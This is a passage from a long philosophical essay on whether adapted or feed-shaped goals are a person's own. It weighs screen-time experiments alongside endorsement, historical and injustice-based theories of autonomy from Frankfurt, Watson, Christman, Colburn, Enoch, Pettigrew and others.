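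In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. In standardised units, well-being improved by 0.46, mental health by 0.57 and accuracy on a test of sustained attention by 0.24. In the test, people pressed a key for pictures of cities and held back for mountains. The comparison group didn't improve on any of these measures until its own block began. People also reported spending more time on a set of offline activities, including hobbies, exercise, reading and seeing friends. This is encouraging for the nurse, but the researchers combined these activities, so we can't tell how much time went to hobbies.

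Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. The main results include people who didn't comply, so low compliance doesn't account for the gains, but the reason for it is unclear. Most participants had said they wanted to use their phones less, so those who lifted the block may have had little control over their use. They may also have lifted it for practical reasons, such as needing a map or a train ticket. And because participants knew that the study was about phones and well-being, some may have reported the improvement they expected. Castelo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is less likely to affect the attention test than the questionnaires.

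Other trials have produced conflicting results on whether people feel better when they cut back. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which took place before the 2020 American election. It had over 35,000 participants, according to Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*. Six weeks off Facebook improved people's emotional state about 15 percent as much as the average psychological intervention does, and six weeks off Instagram about 22 percent as much.

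In a smaller randomised trial, young adults limited social media for three weeks, mostly to 30 minutes a day. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* reports no meaningful gain. Participants had been using social media for nearly three hours a day and had trouble keeping to the limits, so the trial is better evidence of the effect of asking people to cut back than of the effect of cutting back. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a pooled analysis that found no significant effect of abstaining on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. But Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed an earlier review of 27 experiments that had found no effect. They disputed its conclusion,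 partly because it hadn't considered how long each intervention lasted.

Some of the more striking numbers come from weaker study designs. *Social media detox and youth mental health* reports that symptoms of depression fell by 24.8 percent among 295 young adults who chose to take a week off social media. Several psychologists told The Star that the lack of a randomly assigned control group limited the study's value (*Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break*, 2025).

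This dispute has limited bearing on autonomy. The nurse could be equally cheerful after an evening of watching videos and an evening of playing Bach. Blocking the feed in a trial would then not improve her well-being, though she might still have wanted to play.

### Whether people mean it

People may say they want less screen time because it is the respectable thing to say. The Twitter audit and the news experiment do little to rule out this bias. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably also say that doing so left her better off.

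Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment on limits meets the objection better, because participants put up with weeks of inconvenience and had a reason to be honest about how much they valued the limits. They chose between keeping the limits for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money, with a small chance that the researchers would carry out one of their choices. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits, and 58 percent were willing to give up some money. Many still had limits in place six weeks after the final survey. Allcott and colleagues grant that people sometimes accept such restrictions by mistake or to please an experimenter, but think this is unlikely to explain limits kept for so long. Participants who valued the limits more also tended to report more trouble with their phones.

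Willingness to pay and persistence are evidence that a wish is sincere, but they aren't evidence of where it came from. The nurse's friends might have given her the idea that watching videos is shameful, and she might pay quite a lot to avoid watching them.

### Whether the evening was wanted after all

Regret is harder to interpret. Suppose the nurse comes home from a 12-hour shift, watches videos until bedtime, and wishes the next morning that she had practised. By then she is rested and no longer feels how tired she was. Her judgement the night before may have been sound, and the evening she regrets may have been one she wanted.

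Limits that people set a day ahead don't show which preference is their own, because they give the earlier preference power over the later one. In the limit experiment, participants' limits would have cut 53 minutes a day across all apps if applied to their earlier use. Their use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, mostly because they often gave themselves more time. Each extension could have been a lapse, or a sensible decision by someone who now knew how her day had gone.

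Several details narrow the possibilities. People who had no limits or bonus underestimated their future use by only about 4 percent, so the hours mostly didn't surprise them. In the news experiment, people gave their verdicts right after reading, when they were very unlikely to have forgotten what the article was like. They enjoyed the articles picked by actual preference more but thought their time less well spent.

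Participants in the limit experiment had also lived with limits for three weeks before they said what they would pay to keep them. By then they knew what an evening with less Facebook was like and what they missed, so their wish for limits drew on experience and not just on regret about the night before. This is the best answer these studies offer to the objection about regret, but participants may still really have wanted both the limits and the extra time on Facebook, and asking for a price may have favoured one of the two.

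### Less time or different goals

None of the studies reported here shows a lasting change in anyone's goals. The researchers measured minutes, prices, ratings and symptoms. The bonus for using apps less still reduced the time people spent on them six weeks after the payments ended. In the trial of blocked phones, about two thirds of the reduction in screen time had disappeared two weeks after the block ended. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which using the phone an hour less each day for a week had more stable effects on life satisfaction, depression and anxiety after four months than a week of abstaining did.

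*Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a larger planned experiment with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. It may not fill the gap, because its four main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups, and well-being.

There is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose in advance, and that the habit partly sustains itself. These experiments did not test Williams's stronger claim, that feeds slowly replace people's values. To test it, researchers would have to record people's goals, assign some of them to use feeds less, and check much later which goals had survived. Few people would probably keep to such an assignment for a year, given that only a quarter managed ten days out of 14 without mobile internet. Taking one person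 offline while her friends stay online could also change her goals. For example, if the amateur orchestra arranges its rehearsals on Instagram, blocking the nurse's phone might lead her to give up the cello.

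## Testing a goal by whether the person endorses it on reflection

Someone who limits her own phone use wants to use her phone but also wants to use it less, and she acts on the second wish. The endorsement test treats the wish she approves of on reflection as her own.

Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its standard form in 1971. In his terms, as Pomona College's course notes present them, a *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a person's *will* is whichever first-order desire moves her to act. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about the *second-order volition*, a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. In his example, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better, but doesn't want to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order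 volition.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts, all of whom find the drug irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it. He wants to act on the second desire but always acts on the first. Frankfurt argues that by siding with the desire to stay off the drug, the addict makes that desire more truly his own, so it makes sense for him to say that the craving moves him against his will. The *wanton* addict may feel the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, but that his will isn't free because he would take the drug even if he wanted to resist the craving.

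Frankfurt was writing about free will and personhood. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin used a similar idea to define autonomy, which he describes, in the definition Colburn quotes, as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. Both accounts deal well with the unwilling addict. He has reflected on his craving and rejected it, so although he feels it, it isn't his own in the relevant sense.

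### Scrolling against one's wishes

At first, on the evenings she spent watching videos, the nurse wanted to keep watching but hoped she would act on her wish to practise the cello instead. She was an unwilling scroller, so by the endorsement test her goal was to play, even on nights when she didn't touch the cello.

The test succeeds here because the feed had captured her attention without changing her opinion of how she was spending her evenings. It also explains why a time limit on her phone needn't make her less autonomous, since the limit would help her act on a desire she already endorsed. Another nurse might watch the same videos for the same two hours and be glad that she wants to, and by this test she would be spending her evening autonomously.

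### Who endorses the endorser?

If a desire becomes a person's own because she has a second-order desire in its favour, we can ask what makes the second-order desire her own. A third-order desire could support it, but the same question arises about that one, and so on without end.

Frankfurt saw the problem in 1971 and replied that a person can stop the series of higher-order desires by identifying "decisively" with a desire. For example, a man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can say that no further question arises about whether he wants to want that. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that this either fails as a reply or shows that higher-order desires aren't fundamental, because refusing to go any higher is arbitrary unless there is something special about the stopping point. Frankfurt later admitted that his account of decisive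 commitment had been "terribly obscure", according to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

He then compared identification to checking a sum. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone who has added up a column several times eventually decides she needn't check again, though she may not have concluded that further checks would never turn up a conflict. This makes stopping look less arbitrary. But a sum has a right answer, and getting the same total repeatedly is evidence of having found it. It's harder to say what a person has evidence of when she stops questioning a desire.

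Later still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt appealed to a person's *satisfaction* with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance" to them. This ends the regress, because satisfaction isn't a further desire that needs approval. But adaptation also tends to produce satisfaction, as with the fox who has talked himself out of wanting the grapes and no longer feels restless about them.

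### Why higher-order desires should have authority

Watson's deeper question is why a person should care about her higher-order desires in particular. They are still desires, so adding one to an inner conflict only increases "the number of contenders". Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his cravings wins, and a person could be just as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins. Frankfurt allowed that people may form second-order volitions capriciously. The nurse's wish to be moved by Bach, for example, could be passing snobbery.

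Watson would start instead from the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values, for Watson, are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. She acts unfreely when she is moved to do something other than what she judges best. He adds that people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires they want to be moved by. The nurse thinks about the cello suite, not about her desire to play it. If she concludes that it's worth learning, she will then also want to be moved by that desire.

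Watson argues that a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others, so she can't step outside all of them at once. This partly answers the regress. Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *In Defense of the Platonic Model*, defends Watson's theory against the philosopher Sarah Buss's charge that endorsement theories face a vicious regress. But even if a person must judge from some standpoint, she may not have come by hers in a way that makes it her own.

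Frankfurt replied to Watson that people can identify with a desire without approving of it, or while thinking it trivial. The nurse might think a baking programme is rubbish and still watch it wholeheartedly, and her choice to spend the evening that way would seem to be her own. I expect this reply to be more convincing about how people spend an evening than about their goals, since few people organise years of their lives around something they consider worthless.

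### The wife who wishes she didn't mind washing up

Marilyn Friedman imagines an obedient wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wants to be rid of that reluctance. On Frankfurt's account, her reluctance is an alien force, like the craving of an unwilling addict, who wants to be free of his desire for the drug. She would therefore govern herself better by overcoming it. Friedman thinks the wife might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and tried to revise her ideal of obedience. Both the wife and the addict have a desire they want to be rid of, so the structure of their desires alone can't explain why we side with the addict's higher-order desire and against the wife's.

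Watson can deal with one version of the case. He describes people raised to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoil from it even though they see no justification for staying married. They may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about it, but he denies that they value avoiding it. Similarly, if the wife thinks calmly and finds nothing to be said for obedience, then it isn't one of her values, and her reluctance may reflect something she does value. But if she defends obedience fluently and with conviction, it is one of her values by Watson's definition, and Friedman's problem remains.

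Dworkin has another answer, because he also requires *procedural independence*, meaning that nobody has subverted the person's powers of reflection by hypnosis, manipulation or similar means. If the wife's upbringing amounted to brainwashing, her endorsement doesn't count. This is probably the best reply, but it makes the verdict depend on how she came to endorse obedience. Colburn suspects that the hierarchical theory really relies on some other conception of autonomy.

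A supporter of the test could accept this and say that endorsement is necessary, though not sufficient, for a goal to be one's own. Friedman's case is a problem for that claim too, because the wife's reluctance seems to be her own even though she doesn't endorse it.

### When adaptation reaches the higher levels

The wife at least has a conflict that might prompt her to reflect. Pettigrew describes a gay man whose preferences adapt "in a cascade" to a religious community that abhors his sexuality. Relationships with men are closed to him, so he comes to prefer relationships with women. The community also limits what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being someone with that preference, and then to prefer being someone who prefers being such a person.

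By the end, he endorses his preference at every level. A straight man might have the same preferences at every level without having adapted to anything. The endorsement test can't distinguish the two men because it checks only whether a person's preferences at different levels agree.

Adaptation can also start with a second-order desire. Enoch points out that the fox may want to stop wanting the grapes while he still wants them, and that this desire may help him stop. If it does, he ends up with the desires he wanted to have.

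Enoch's hardest case is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat far more than he needs. She prefers this, identifies with the preference, and has no higher-order desire against it. Frankfurt's account would make her autonomous, but Enoch thinks her complete lack of inner conflict makes her less so. He believes the case counts equally against any theory based only on the person's psychology. That includes the philosopher John Christman's theory, which adds a condition about how the preference formed but still relies on the person's own reflection to assess it.

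A defender of the test can accept the result and say that if no part of the woman objects, no one is overriding her wishes, and her hunger is bad or unjust for other reasons. Enoch calls this answer depressing because it would mark oppression's "absolute victory", and he would accept it only if there were no alternative. It also has the odd consequence that if the woman still had one doubt, her family could make her more autonomous by talking her out of it.

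### When the question never comes up

Diverted attention causes a different problem. The hungry woman would answer at once if asked whether she approves of her preference, but her answer is unreliable. After a year of watching videos in the evenings, the nurse may never have asked herself whether she approves of spending them that way.

In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) says that people can step back from their own minds and approve or disapprove of "what we notice ourselves feeling". But what a person notices depends on her attention. The nurse might have wondered about how she spends her evenings during a quiet half hour after supper. If the feed now fills that half hour, she loses the occasion to reflect as well as the practice.

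Frankfurt acknowledged in 1971 that adults sometimes act wantonly, on desires about which they have no second-order volition. Someone acting this way neither wants to be moved by the desire nor wants not to be. That describes the nurse on the sofa fairly well. She doesn't endorse her watching or reject it, so she has no opinion that a test of actual endorsement could use.

The satisfaction version looks worse, because someone absorbed in a video feels no resistance to watching it, so distraction could pass for endorsement. Frankfurt tried to rule this out by requiring that a person's satisfaction come from understanding her own condition rather than from thoughtlessness, but this means she still has to notice her condition.

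Asking a person whether she endorses her goal isn't quite enough, because she also has to think of the alternative. The nurse might say that she is happy watching videos, but if a friend thought to ask about the cello, she might also say that she would rather be someone who still played it.

### What she would say if she thought about it

An obvious fix is to ask what a person *would* endorse. Colburn requires only that she be disposed to judge something valuable if she reflected on it. He imagines someone gifted at both piano and genetics who devotes herself to curing cancer without ever weighing it against music. She knew the alternatives and could have explained her choice, so he counts her as endorsing it implicitly. This seems right, because it would be strange if her life's work became her own only once she had thought about it.

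Asking what a person would endorse if she reflected helps with inattention. It doesn't matter that the nurse hasn't thought about the cello if we can work out what she would conclude. The test helps much less with adaptation, because the hungry woman would reflect using the values she already has and approve of her hunger again.

The result also depends on the circumstances in which we imagine the person reflecting. On the sofa after a long shift, the nurse might conclude that the feed is exactly what she needs. During a week off, just after hearing a friend play, she might be appalled by how she spends her evenings. The test therefore gives conflicting results unless someone specifies which occasion counts.

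Whoever chooses when to ask can greatly influence the answer. A company could ask its users right after the funniest video of the night whether they had spent their time well, while a campaigner against phones could ask on Sunday morning. Asking in what Watson calls a cool and non-self-deceptive moment looks more neutral and is a sensible place to start. But calm doesn't undo years of adaptation, and the hungry woman isn't obviously deceiving herself about anything.

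We could make the conditions more demanding by asking what a person would endorse if she had never faced a closed option. If the bursary had stayed open, the nurse might now want to be a doctor. But she would also have lived a different life for several years, and it isn't clear why what she would want after that life should determine whether her actual goal is her own. We would also be assuming that closed options distort people's judgement, when we wanted to use the test to find out whether they do.

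A better reply is to ask under different conditions and see whether the answer changes. If a father would endorse his wish to be around for his children whether he was tired, rested, cheerful or gloomy, we don't have to decide which mood to trust. This test probably settles a large share of ordinary goals. It settles less about the cello, where the answer may well depend on the occasion. It can also mislead when a person has adapted thoroughly to their circumstances, because they may give the same answer every time.

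### Endorsing a goal before and after it changes

People's higher-order preferences also change over time. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the example of a man who has worked all morning and would like five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want thirty, and that he will regret it afterwards. His preferences run as follows:

| | Before logging on | While online | Afterwards |
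|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Five minutes | Thirty minutes | Five minutes |
| Second choice | None | Five minutes | None |
| Last choice | Thirty minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

If, while online, he still wishes that he wanted to stop, he is an unwilling scroller and the endorsement test works. But his higher-order preferences may have shifted too. Watson noticed that a desire can "color" a person's judgement, so that he thinks something is worthwhile only while he wants it. The man would then endorse his scrolling throughout the thirty minutes.

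This suggests that we should ask him before or afterwards. Pettigrew shows why that can't be a general rule. Someone with close friends and a voluntary job may not want children, yet know that if she adopted a child she would come to value being a parent more than her present life. She doesn't now endorse the preferences she would have then. If a goal needed her earlier approval, her love for her child would fail the test, as would much else that people learn to care about. But requiring approval only at the time would let the willing addict pass.

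Later approval is no more reliable as a test of whether a goal is the person's own. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant person into adopting a child. When the person learns what the government did, she is glad, because she now loves the child. She endorses the result and even the method, but the method still seems incompatible with her autonomy.

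Pettigrew argues that higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, often can't settle whether to listen to a person's earlier or later self, because they often change together with her first-order preferences. A woman without children may prefer to be someone who puts her friends first. If she becomes a parent, she may then prefer to be someone who puts her child first, so she would endorse her priorities both before and after the change.

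The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo reaches a related conclusion about well-being. She argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from the perspective of one time in her life and bad for her from the perspective of another. The nurse's contentment might be good for her from her present perspective and bad for her from the one she had when she wanted to be a doctor. This may be right about how well her life is going, but it is less help to someone who has to decide today how much weight to give her consent to a ten-year nursing contract.

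Pettigrew himself would choose between such selves by averaging the values they assign to each option. He offers this as a theory of rational choice, not of autonomy, but it can be applied here. Suppose the nurse once valued a career in medicine at 9 and one in nursing at 4, and now values them at 4 and 7. If both selves count equally, medicine scores higher, by 6.5 to 5.5. If her present self gets three quarters of the weight, nursing scores higher, by 6.25 to 5.25. Nursing comes out ahead whenever the present self's share is above 62.5 percent, but the endorsement test gives us no way to decide what that share should be.

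The philosopher Michael Bratman gives more authority to a person's long-term plans and policies, which connect what she does at different times. For example, she enrols in a course this year because she intends to practise a profession later, and she turns down other things to make room for it. A policy about which desires to act on can represent her own standpoint because it helps connect her actions over time, and not just because it is of a higher order. This is a promising answer to Watson's question about authority. It also favours the man's settled policy of five minutes over a wish for thirty that will have passed by half past one.

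But people have to be able to change their plans. Pettigrew objects that a stricter theory, which requires a person to follow her chosen plan to the letter, would bind her to "the dead hand of the past". Once we allow revisions, we need to know which are really hers. A plan can also adapt to the options closed to her as readily as a preference can. The hungry woman, for example, may have organised her whole life around feeding her husband.

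The conflict between selves also affects how we should think about limits. An app that logs the man off after five minutes removes the option he will most want by then. Pettigrew notes that this seems to make the later self less autonomous if autonomy belongs to each self separately. If it belongs to the whole person, the man has simply chosen how to spend his own afternoon.

### The nurse's two lost goals

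The nurse shows no sign of wishing that she still wanted to be a doctor, so by the endorsement test her preference for nursing is her own. She would presumably say the same if she reflected calmly, so the hypothetical version of the test gives the same result. But she would pass whether watching the doctors on her ward had taught her something about the job or she had soured on medicine because she couldn't afford it. Her endorsement shows that she isn't at odds with her preference, but it is very weak evidence that she didn't adapt.

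With the cello, the test's result changes over the year. Early on, the evenings she spent watching videos went against a goal she still endorsed, so by the test the pull of the feed wasn't her own. By the end of the year, it's unclear what she would be endorsing. She stopped counting the cello among her goals, perhaps without ever coming to prefer videos to Bach, and a test that requires actual endorsement yields no result for a loss she hasn't considered. Bratman's emphasis on plans is useful here because she decided to drop her plan to study medicine but never decided to drop the cello.

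If she did consider it, with the cello in front of her and on different kinds of evenings, she might be dismayed. The hypothetical test would then count the loss as something that happened to her against her own standards. She might instead be untroubled and say that she used to enjoy the cello and now enjoys other things. Enoch allows that preferences may sometimes change rationally when attention moves from one desirable thing to another. If she gave the same answer each time, that would be fairly good evidence that she accepts the change. But she would be answering after a year on the feed, and we would still want to know whether that year had shaped her answer.

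## Testing a goal by how it was formed

We have to look at the nurse's past as well as at what she thinks now to find out whether a year on the feed has shaped her opinion of how she spends her evenings. According to *Autonomy and History* (2014), philosophers of autonomy commonly hold that a desire is autonomous only if it came about in the right way.

The example that best shows why is in Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, and Hakli and Mäkelä quote it at length in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that many things matter more than philosophy, and she likes her life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to work out what drives Ann,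 then brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. Like Ann, she endorses her priorities when she reflects critically on them.

Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. No version of the endorsement test can give that result, because the two women would answer every question about their values alike, whether they were tired or rested, cheerful or gloomy. Since their present minds match in every relevant way, the difference in their autonomy has to come from their pasts.

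Some philosophers deny that there is a difference. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's view that if a person stands wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits with the rest of her mind, how she got it doesn't affect her responsibility for acting on it. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends a similar view using a version of the story in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that it is reasonable to blame her if she then hurts someone out of malice, because blame responds to the ill will a person shows and not to where it came from.

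He may be right about blame, but that doesn't settle whether the values are Beth's own. A student could fairly resent the new Beth for a cruel remark and still think the dean took away the life she had chosen. Enoch also treats responsibility and autonomy as separate questions.

One could also object that the brainwashers must have damaged Beth's ability to criticise her own values, so her present mind does differ from Ann's. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that they could leave this ability intact. They would only have to make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them.

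### Being stuck with a value

On Mele's theory, as Weimer explains it, a value isn't authentically a person's own if she is under a certain kind of compulsion to have it. Roughly, this means she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and as a result is practically unable to get rid of it. Beth's devotion to philosophy fits this description. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the compulsion themselves.

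The implication for the fox is less clear. His low opinion of the grapes didn't come from assessing them, so it probably bypassed his judgement. But he may be able to change it. If he could notice that his opinion fell just when he gave up jumping, and talk himself out of it, he isn't under compulsion in Mele's sense.

Forming a desire autonomously doesn't guarantee that it stays autonomous either. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. It is no longer autonomous, even though she developed it autonomously. To cover such cases, Mele once proposed that a person autonomously keeps a desire only if she is able to shed it or doesn't rationally judge that she should. The nurse could be in a milder version of Alice's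 position if she had sensibly installed the video app to watch cello lessons.

### Would she keep the goal if she knew its history?

John Christman tries to take account of how a desire was formed while leaving the verdict to the person herself. Quante (2012), in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*, explains that Christman started from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

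In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) notes that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his "crotchety old teacher" used. If he would have resisted those lessons, the 1991 conditions seem to imply that his love of playing isn't his own, which looks wrong. His later work counts a desire as a person's own only if she wouldn't feel alienated from the desire itself after reflecting on it critically and at length in light of how it arose. A pianist who hated her lessons can easily meet this condition.

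We can sometimes carry out Christman's later test, which is one of its attractions. A friend could put the nurse's old application forms beside the letter saying the bursary had closed, and point out that she started calling medicine a miserable career about two months after the letter. The nurse might be shaken and stop trusting her opinion of medicine. Or she might agree that the timing looks suspicious and say that she loves her ward anyway.

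But a person's history also shapes how she answers. Weimer argues that this leaves Christman with the problem of the twins, because Beth would reflect on the brainwashing using the values the brainwashers gave her. She might be furious with the dean and still glad that she finally takes philosophy seriously. Christman could reply that brainwashing distorts reflection, so her answer doesn't count. That seems right about brainwashing, but he would then need an independent way to recognise which histories distort reflection, and that is much of what we wanted from the test.

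### Influences that depend on ignorance

Colburn offers an independent way to recognise at least some adaptive preferences. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself if she meets two conditions. The *endorsement* condition is that she judges her aims to be valuable, or would if she reflected. The *independence* condition is that nothing interferes with her reflection in a way that stops the decision from being hers.

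The result of this test depends almost entirely on what counts as interference. Colburn's partial answer is *covert influence*, an influence that explains a person's commitment only as long as they don't know that it does. His main example, taken from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. In the interval, the audience want ice cream, and if anyone asked them why, they would probably say that it's nice.

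Suppose the manager then tells the customers what he has done. Some will disown the desire, and any craving they still feel will be unwelcome. Others will say that they now want ice cream because the room is hot and they like it. Colburn concludes that the adverts could explain a sincere preference only while they stayed hidden.

An influence can be hidden without being covert in this sense. A man may not realise that the bakery smells wonderful because he skipped breakfast, but he will be just as hungry once someone tells him. Crisp's example of a more ordinary covert influence is an advert for Pongo Peach cosmetics, which works by linking the product to an unconscious desire for adventure. If the advert openly told adventurous people to buy this make-up, they would laugh at it.

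The fox is under covert influence because he would stop believing the grapes are sour if he learned where that belief came from. Someone engaged in character planning, who deliberately changes his own wants, is not under covert influence, and Colburn adds that this is true even if he uses covert means. A man who can't change his wants by himself might hire an expert in hidden persuasion, but he would still be aware of his decision to do so.

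The cinema example has a gap, though. A customer might hear the announcement, be unable to think of any other reason for wanting ice cream, and cheerfully buy one. The adverts still seem to explain why she wants it, although she now knows about them. By Colburn's definition they didn't influence her covertly, even though she saw the same frames as the man beside her who threw his away.

Colburn wrote about adverts, but many phone users resemble this customer. In the experiments on reward and attention, people who knew that looking at a distractor could cost them money still looked at it. More than half of the participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's study said they used their phones too much, and went on doing so. The nurse could give a talk at a school about how notifications hold people's attention and then watch videos until midnight. If the feed holds her attention just as well when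 she knows how it works, its influence on her isn't covert.

Colburn can still object to the feed. He says that independence requires freedom from covert influence, but not that this is enough. And early in the year, when the nurse wished she were playing the cello, her watching didn't reflect what she judged valuable. It is harder to object on his theory to her watching at the end of the year if she understands how the feed works and doesn't mind.

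The feed could covertly weaken her interest in the cello even if its pull on her is overt. Suppose she says she has grown out of playing, but a friend points out that her phone has filled every half hour in which she would have thought of it. If she is startled and tunes the cello that weekend, her loss of interest depended on her not knowing its cause, but it didn't if she agrees with her friend and still doesn't play. Disclosure is easy, and worth trying with anyone who has lost interest in something they loved and can't explain why. But a warning label will help less the more a feed resembles hunger rather than the Pongo Peach advert.

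### Preferences shaped by injustice

The woman who goes hungry to overfeed her husband may not be under covert influence either. She may know that she learned this preference from a community that expects it of wives, and still hold it. Enoch points out that she could have formed it without anyone coercing or manipulating her, so a list of such influences might not cover her case. He also doubts that we can define coercion and manipulation without moral terms, and he wants an explanation of why the items on the list belong together.

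Enoch's own criterion is openly moral. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violate the person's own rights or entitlements shaped it "in the appropriate way". A social order that routinely wrongs the hungry woman shaped her preference. When she acts on that preference, she lets her oppressors shape her life, whether or not she endorses it, so Enoch compares her to a pawn in somebody else's game.

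The fox in the fable passes the test because nobody wronged him. Enoch then imagines a version in which the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily reach them, but Aesop took them away because he needed a plot. If the fox then came to prefer going without them, his preference would not be autonomous.

A preference can pass the test even if an injustice helped to cause it. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and locks him in a room for years with a piano and little else. He comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. Enoch thinks this love is his own, although the kidnapping helped to cause it, because the injustice of his confinement was incidental to how he came to like the piano. He admits that he can't say exactly what makes a causal chain the wrong kind, and relies on our usually being able to recognize one.

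The deficit is larger when the injustice is more serious or did more to shape the preference. A person can make such a preference her own by endorsing it later, perhaps after understanding what was wrong with its origins, as long as the endorsement is itself autonomous. Someone who sees injustice nearly everywhere must conclude that many of our preferences are not fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this, and calls it a worry about politics rather than about his theory.

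He credits Rosa Terlazzo with an earlier theory that also morally evaluates how a preference formed, though hers is based on the value of the options the person had.

Under Enoch's criterion, the two foxes could change their minds through exactly the same steps, yet only one would end up with a preference of his own. I find this hard to accept. The injustice clearly gives the second fox a complaint against Aesop, but whether it also makes his preference less his own depends on how seriously we take the metaphor of authorship. Enoch can say that bad luck merely limits what a person can write, whereas an oppressor takes the pen. That reply has some force where the oppressor wants the victim to have the new preference, but Aesop wanted only a story, not a change in what the fox preferred.

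### An activist and an upbringing

Pettigrew accepts that how a preference formed can make it less autonomous, but offers two counterexamples to Enoch's criterion. In the first, a gay man in a severely homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He realises he can't end police intimidation and street attacks by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value working with others so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. He adapted because acting alone was not a real option, and oppression directly shaped his new preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous.

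Enoch could say that the activist has made the preference his own. This may well be true, since political groups talk a lot about why they do what they do. But it would be odd if the preference had been defective until then. The activist seems to have discovered something good about working with others, and he might have done so without ever examining where his new preference came from.

In the other example, a society lets boys grow up without criticism or punishment because it believes they are innately wise. It raises girls roughly as many parents today would raise any child, with plenty of freedom but also criticism when they are selfish, cruel or violent. The men turn out badly, while the women have sound values. The society is unjust and treats women as less autonomous, yet Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's values are less their own.

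This example seems weaker against Enoch, whose test requires an injustice towards the person who has the preference. The society restricts the girls because it thinks less of them, which is an insult. But if all children are owed some moral education, the boys didn't get what they were owed, while the restrictions themselves may not violate the girls' rights.

Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's criterion may be circular. He imagines a society that offers women roles in caring for others and men roles that reward self-interest. The women become moderately altruistic and the men moderately self-centred, and everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way, because satisfying such preferences doesn't count in a society's favour. But on Enoch's criterion, whether their preferences are adaptive in the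 bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks that we couldn't find out the answer to either question, and that there might not be one.

Enoch partly anticipated this circularity. He says we can't define the relevant injustice as the damage to autonomy we are trying to explain. So he needs to identify injustice in some other way, and often he can. For example, a law that bars women from becoming surgeons is unjust whether or not any woman wants to be one. The circularity is a more serious problem for people who judge a society mainly by how well it satisfies its members' preferences, and for cases like Pettigrew's, where it isn't clear that anyone has broken a rule or denied someone an opportunity.

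### What the pressure did

In a newer account, Pettigrew (2026) keeps the idea that unjust pressure matters but adds that how the pressure worked also matters. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, which *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* accepted in May 2026, he compares several mechanisms and asks which produce preferences that can support effective consent. He summarises his answer in an essay of the same name on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

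Suppose you offer a visitor an ornament because you always want others to have what they want. You became like this because your family punished you whenever you wanted something for yourself. Having selfless preferences was safer than pretending to have them, since you might slip up while pretending. Pettigrew thinks the visitor would do some wrong by taking the ornament, though less than if you hadn't offered it.

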